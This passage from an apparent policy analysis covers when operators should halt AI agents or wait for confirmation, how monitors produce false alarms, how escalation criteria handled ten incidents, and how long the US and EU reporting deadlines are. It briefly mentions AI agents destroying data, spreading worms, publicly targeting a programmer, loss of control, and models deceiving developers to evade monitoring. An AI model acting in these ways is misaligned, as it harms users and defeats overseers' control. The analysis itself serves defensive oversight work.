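| 3 hours | €1.2 million | Act | 8% |
| 1 hour | €25 million | Act | 0.4% |

Nobody knows *p* or *T* exactly during an incident, but the best choice is often the same across a wide range of estimates. If harm doubles every hour, acting now is better than waiting whether the chance of a real incident is 1% or 50%.

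Faster checks make waiting safer. With these costs, checking first is better if harm takes longer to double than the check takes to finish. If staff could learn as much in one hour as they now do in six, they could check first unless harm doubled in less than an hour.

The rule understates the cost of waiting in one respect, because it assumes that a check never dismisses a real alarm. OpenAI's staff made roughly this mistake on 27 June. If a check has a 10% chance of dismissing a real alarm, and that would let harm grow by a further €20 million, waiting costs another €400,000 on average. At a six-hour doubling time, that doubles the cost of waiting.

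When harm grows in jumps, as it did at Hugging Face, the left side of the rule should instead be *p* times the extra harm the operator expects during the check. The rule also omits the option of ignoring an alarm, which matters when alarms are frequent and nearly all false.

### Cheap first steps and repeated false alarms

An operator can often start with a much cheaper step than a full shutdown, such as pausing one message channel, which might cost €50,000 if the alarm is false. The right side of the rule then falls from €400,000 to €20,000, so acting now is better whenever harm doubles in less than about three and a half days. If the pause prevented only half of the extra harm, that threshold would drop to about 44 hours.

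The first step should also be easy to reverse. Suspending an account is easy to undo, while deleting it may destroy work and evidence. Staff can investigate during the suspension while the harm grows more slowly or not at all.

Chatham House, a British policy institute, recommends that developers build in circuit breakers and kill switches. A circuit breaker diverts a model's output when it meets a set condition, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon. A kill switch pauses or shuts down the whole system. A circuit breaker is usually less disruptive, so it is reasonable to trigger it on weaker evidence. A shutdown can be as fast as OpenAI's 35-second halt, but a needless one could still be disruptive if restarting the work takes days.

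Cheap steps matter because most alarms about rare events are false, even when the monitor is good. Imagine a company with a million agent sessions a day, of which ten misbehave. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. Staff get about 1,009 alarms a day, and fewer than 1% are real. The company can't stop all its agents for each alarm, but if pausing a single session costs €10, it can pause every flagged session for about €10,000 a day.

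Running a second monitor with the same error rates on only the flagged sessions would leave about eight real alarms and one false one, raising the chance that an alarm is real to about 89%. This assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both use the same model.

Repeated false alarms raise *F*, because people stop responding. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

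If one needless shutdown makes staff 10% less likely to respond to the next alarm, and that alarm has a 20% chance of signalling a €10 million loss, this adds €200,000 to the expected cost of the shutdown. In the earlier example, the added cost lowers the break-even doubling time from six hours to about 5.3 hours. One false alarm has little effect, but after a long series staff could learn to ignore the monitor.

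### Acting before anyone confirms harm

The escalation framework of Gomez and colleagues names three events that should trigger international action before anyone has confirmed harm:

- an AI system helps somebody with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- somebody steals a model's weights
- a developer loses control of a model

Gomez and colleagues justify triggers that don't require confirmed harm when the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the dangerous event and the harm it causes. For instance, a developer may notice that model weights were stolen but cannot see what the thieves do next. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado expect that a rule requiring confirmed harm would lead to escalation only after severe damage has spread.

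The decision rule supports them. If a developer can't observe the harm, it will rarely learn by waiting whether the alarm was false. *q* is then close to zero, and the developer gains almost nothing from the delay.

Other dangerous industries already work this way. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) describes a US nuclear operator that had to notify the regulator in 2024 because a plant's secondary containment hadn't worked for eight hours. This barrier helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, but there was no sign that one would occur. Notifying a regulator is far less disruptive than evacuating a town, so much weaker evidence can justify it.

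### How the criteria handled ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested their framework by applying its eight criteria to ten documented incidents. The criteria cover AI's role in causing the incident, exclusions such as military use, the three immediate triggers, links to similar incidents, the type and severity of harm, spread across borders, irreversible harm, and near misses. "Escalate" means an incident needs international coordination, and "alert" means countries should share information or offer support.

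| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-backed hacking with Claude Code; non-consensual deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns; propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook; an agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

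The framework worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. It worked less well on harm that builds up from many small cases. A single deepfake might score 2 or 3 on the five-point severity scale, which is too low to escalate. The Grok incident qualified for escalation only because the criteria allowed assessors to group images with a common cause. California's SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no provision for adding cases together.

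Some legal thresholds are also hard to apply under pressure. An engineer can't quickly tell whether an event infringes EU law protecting fundamental rights, which is one of the AI Act's tests for a serious incident. SB 53 sets clearer thresholds for catastrophic risk, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. But a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall below both thresholds.

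Widespread ongoing harm would also keep the alarm on permanently. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and harm on that scale would always meet the criteria for cross-border spread. Gomez and colleagues propose copying banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The trigger would be an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of harm. That requires agreed categories and continuous data, but companies have so far published only occasional snapshots.

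The results for Grok and the chatbots are less secure than the table suggests. Gomez and colleagues say that grouping cases allowed both incidents to pass the severity test, which requires level 4, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no way to combine these scores. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement.

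The test also shows little about how many harmless events the criteria would escalate in ordinary use, because it used ten incidents that were already well known. Gomez and colleagues also decided against making speed a separate criterion, because they reasoned that it affects urgency but not whether to escalate. This is a serious gap for decisions about timing. In the earlier example, the same alarm justifies waiting if harm doubles every 12 hours, but immediate action if it doubles every three.

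### When it makes sense to wait for confirmation

Waiting for confirmation is worthwhile when harm grows slowly, checks are quick and the response is expensive or hard to reverse. If harm in the earlier example doubled once a week, six hours of checking would add about €10,000 in expected harm and save €400,000 by avoiding needless responses.

The alleged ricin plot that Indian authorities disrupted is a reasonable example of when not to launch an international response. No one had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. The police had already stopped the immediate danger, and an international response could have diverted experts from actual AI failures.

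Waiting can also improve the response. Responders who first studied the TanStack worm, for example, could avoid triggering it to delete files. Some epidemic models favour waiting because cases rebound, but this is a weaker argument for AI incidents because the models rely on immunity, which AI systems rarely gain.

The calculation assumes that the response starts as soon as the check ends, unless the check reveals a false alarm. In practice, an investigation can drag on, or staff can drop it without a clear answer. An operator who decides to wait should therefore set a time limit and name the person who will order the response when the time runs out.

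### Making speed matter less

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad set of defences against AI risks and call resilience the most neglected of them. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend only on aligning models or restricting access to them. They also expect the pace of AI's effects on society to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities.

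Resilience is most attractive when no response could be fast enough. A backup that the agent couldn't reach would have helped in the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, where a better monitor wouldn't have. Such protection also doesn't depend on anyone judging whether an alarm is real.

Resilience lowers *L* in the decision rule, which gives the operator more time to check. If better backups and isolation cut the loss in the example from €2 million to €500,000, the break-even doubling time falls from six hours to about 2.6 hours. Checking first would then be better even for harm that doubles every three hours.

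But this gain is only two doublings, so if harm doubles hourly, it returns to its original level after two hours. Organisations also have to pay for resilience even if no incident occurs. The argument that organisations set the pace fits AI's gradual effects on society better than it fits an incident among AI agents, because agents can copy each other's behaviour without waiting for any organisation to change. Kapoor and colleagues are right that faster detection alone is a poor defence, but an operator with fast-spreading agents still needs a way to stop them quickly.

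### Notifying the government within 24 hours

Ortega, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes that developers notify a US government agency immediately after discovering an incident, and within 24 hours at the latest. The agency could then coordinate containment, for example by bringing electricity companies together after an AI-assisted attack on the grid.

The deadline is a compromise, because developers need time to understand an event and consult experts, but the agency may need to act before they have finished. Ortega modelled it on existing rules. US nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an event, depending on its severity, and laboratories have 24 hours after a genetically engineered organism escapes containment. Airlines must report accidents immediately.

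To allow quick decisions, Ortega would have each developer write a "national security case" before releasing a model, which is a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. An incident is then "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". If a developer has claimed that its model can't help a novice attack the power grid, and someone uses it to do so, staff know at once that they have to report it. This definition should also limit the number of false reports the agency has to investigate.

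A developer could avoid reports by making fewer claims. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case before release. The proposal also covers only publicly released models, so it might have missed the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in OpenAI's own tests. Ortega says developers could write similar cases for internal use.

### Reporting deadlines, counted in doublings

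California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), developers of the most capable models must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can file reports.

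New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 72 hours begin once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by delaying a formal finding. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* sets penalties for large developers that fail to report, of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

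Article 73 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives providers of high-risk systems up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if somebody has died, and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. This in effect postpones the reporting deadlines too.

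In the EU, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks already have to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets deadlines of two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

The table shows how much harm would grow before each deadline if it doubled daily:

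| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Deadline | Growth by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortega's proposal | Proposal | 24 hours | 2 times |
| SB 53 | In force | 15 days | About 33,000 times |
| SB 53, imminent danger | In force | 24 hours | 2 times |
| RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | 8 times |
| RAISE Act, imminent danger | In force from 1 January 2027 | 24 hours | 2 times |
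| EU code of practice | Voluntary | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 4, 32, about 1,000 or about 33,000 times |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Postponed | 2, 10 or 15 days | 4, about 1,000 or about 33,000 times |

Few incidents could keep doubling for 15 days without reaching saturation, so the largest factors mean that an incident may be over before the authorities hear of it. This can happen even with a short reporting deadline. The ChainDrop worm infected 444 packages in under four hours. The intrusion into Hugging Face ended 58 hours after the first leak, so even a 72-hour deadline counted from that leak would have expired after the attack ended.

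The reporting period also often starts late. Both state laws count a theft of weights or a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. (The broader SB 53 wording that Gomez and colleagues quote, which includes property damage, comes from the law's section on whistleblowers.) Both laws also count a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Nobody reported deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face intrusion, so the deception clause is probably the only one that could have covered it.

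### Developers can act before they report

The growth figures overstate the effect of these laws, because a developer can act before it reports. A company with 15 days to file a report can stop its agents in the first minute. The deadlines therefore limit only how long outsiders wait to learn of an incident.

That reply is good when the developer can see and stop all of the harm itself, but much weaker when only others can act. The npm registry could remove infected packages, but it couldn't rely on the programmers whose accounts the worm had stolen to notice in time. After a theft of model weights, other companies with the same weakness need a warning. Outsiders can also question a bad decision, such as the one on 27 June, but only if they know about the alarm. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers usually see the early signs first and have the least incentive to report them.

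A quick report shortens only the time outsiders take to detect an incident. Someone in government still has to decide on a measure and carry it out. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review the reports it receives and allows it to pass them on to other authorities, but sets no deadline for either step.

Chatham House suggests preparing emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions agreed beforehand. Governments could then demand data or impose temporary restrictions, subject to scrutiny and limits set by the courts. Automatic powers would let governments act sooner, but false alarms would also trigger them. They are easiest to justify for steps that do little harm and can be reversed, such as demanding a company's logs or pausing one service for a day. A long shutdown of a widely used model would need stronger evidence, which officials could gather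 during the pause.
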